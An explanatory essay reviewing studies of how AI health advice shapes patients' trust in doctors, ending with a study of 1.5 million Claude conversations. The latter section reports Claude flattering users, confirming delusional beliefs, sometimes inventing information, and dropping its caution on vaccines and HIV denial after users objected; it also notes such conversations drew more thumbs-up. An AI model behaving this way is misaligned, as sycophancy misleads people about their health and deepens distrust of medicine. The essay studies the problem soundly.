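*Patients using AI trust their doctors more* (Yesil, 2026), a more hopeful report from October 2026, summarised research from China. For that research, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people and surveyed 546, all of whom had used AI to interpret symptoms or get health advice. The report's headline goes further than the evidence, because the study had no group of non-users and so can't show whether patients who use AI trust their doctors more than other patients do.

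Ding and Wang found that users who thought better of the AI's explanations also trusted physicians more. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust was also higher among people who said AI had agreed with their doctors, and among people who said it had helped them understand their doctors' reasoning. The trust questions covered competence, honesty and goodwill, which makes them an unusually good measure of institutional trust, although they were about physicians rather than a hospital or agency.

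The survey questioned participants only once, and the analysis didn't adjust for age, health or anything else. People who are trusting in general may think well of both doctors and AI. Participants who scored high on one of the six main measures tended to score high on the others, which could also happen if some of them gave high marks to everything. The AI consultation and the medical visit didn't have to be about the same illness.

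The interviews show more about how a chatbot might raise trust. One participant with stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. The AI and the doctor both gave the person's recent diet as a more likely cause, and the participant became more willing to accept the diagnosis and trusted the doctor more. Others had suspected doctors of prescribing unnecessary treatment, and became less suspicious when they got explanations from AI that their doctors hadn't given in hurried consultations. Some people who usually avoided hospitals went because of the AI's advice not to wait.

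When the AI and a doctor disagreed, trust in the doctor could fall. Another participant had radiating pain, which the AI thought might be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the patient lost trust in the first. The first doctor may not have deserved all of that loss, since it was reasonable to check for another cause when there was no rash.

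An experiment also suggests that disagreement from an AI can damage a doctor's image. Participants took part in an online stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. The doctor seemed lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed (Shannon, 2026, *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*). Participants were judging one simulated doctor, and people might be more forgiving of a real doctor they had known for years.

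The two findings are compatible because patients judge a doctor partly by whether the advice fits what they have already heard, as in the earlier Bayesian example. The overall effect then depends on how often the AI's advice matches the doctor's. Suppose, for illustration, that each match raises a patient's trust in the doctor by one point and each mismatch lowers it by four. AI would raise trust on average if the advice matched more than 80% of the time.

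A patient who already distrusts doctors may well see more disagreement than that. The participant with stomach pain benefited because the AI contradicted the patient's theory. A sycophantic chatbot would have supported the theory, and the doctor's diagnosis would then have conflicted with two opinions instead of one. The same chatbot could therefore increase trust among patients who ask open questions and reduce it among those who arrive with a suspicion, and a survey average would hide this difference.

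Doctors often can't respond to the disagreement because they don't know about it. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees hid that their questions came from AI because they feared offending the doctor. Those who mentioned it generally reported helpful replies, although they may have chosen to tell doctors who seemed approachable. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 78% of 115 respondents hadn't discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. Asking "Have you looked this up with AI, and what did it say?" might uncover a misunderstanding that a doctor would otherwise mistake for stubbornness.

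Doctors who advertise their own use of AI may lose some of patients' trust. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. Mentioning that the doctor used AI, even for administration, made the doctor seem slightly less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and people less willing to book an appointment.

### Real conversations with Claude

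Surveys capture only what users notice and remember. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

One of the things they looked for was "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. They distinguished between three levels:

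- **Mild:** Claude flattered the user or let a minor factual error pass.
- **Moderate:** It validated a questionable belief, failed to challenge a misperception or gave biased information.
- **Severe:** It confirmed a delusional belief, for example by telling the user they were right about a government plot, or it made up information.

Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, the user also showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on the belief. Sharma and colleagues consider the second figure a likely minimum, since people can be misled without showing it in the chat. They add that, at the 0.076% rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

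The percentages are low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software development, where such problems are rare. About 5% of health and wellness conversations raised a moderate or severe concern, but that figure includes users who let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them, so the share in which Claude encouraged false beliefs is lower.

These figures also cannot be converted into a share of users. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one in a year, but they are probably concentrated among a much smaller number of people who keep returning to the same belief.

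Claude seldom invented facts in the moderate and severe cases. Most often it validated what the user already thought, and the user then built on its reply. One group of severe cases concerned medicine, including vaccine safety, HIV denial and home-made treatments. In these cases, Claude gave up its initial caution after users objected, and users dismissed the scientific consensus as corrupt. This is the study's closest evidence on institutional distrust, and it shows that ordinary conversations can reinforce it without any instruction to promote a conspiracy theory. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many conversations this group contained, and they couldn't measure what users had believed or whom they had trusted beforehand.

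The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But users gave below-average ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, such as by sending a message that didn't sound like them. People can regret a message once they see the reply, but someone who has accepted a false theory about a hospital may never discover the mistake.

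The ratings apply to whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and can't show how the same users would have rated a more accurate answer. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe problems of any kind rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the people leaving ratings had changed.

The classification also depends on what an AI model can infer from a transcript. Sharma and colleagues found that the model's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of cases, but that margin includes confusing moderate with severe. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether a particular hospital concealed an error. If it did, a conversation that accurately confirmed the patient's suspicion might be classified as a distortion.

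The study has no matching count of conversations in which Claude corrected a false suspicion. If Claude talked someone out of a vaccine myth, the classifier would have recorded no distortion, just as it would for a request to fix a spreadsheet. To compare the two, researchers would have to collect every conversation in which a user voices a suspicion about a doctor or health agency, then count how often the chatbot confirmed it, corrected it or did neither.
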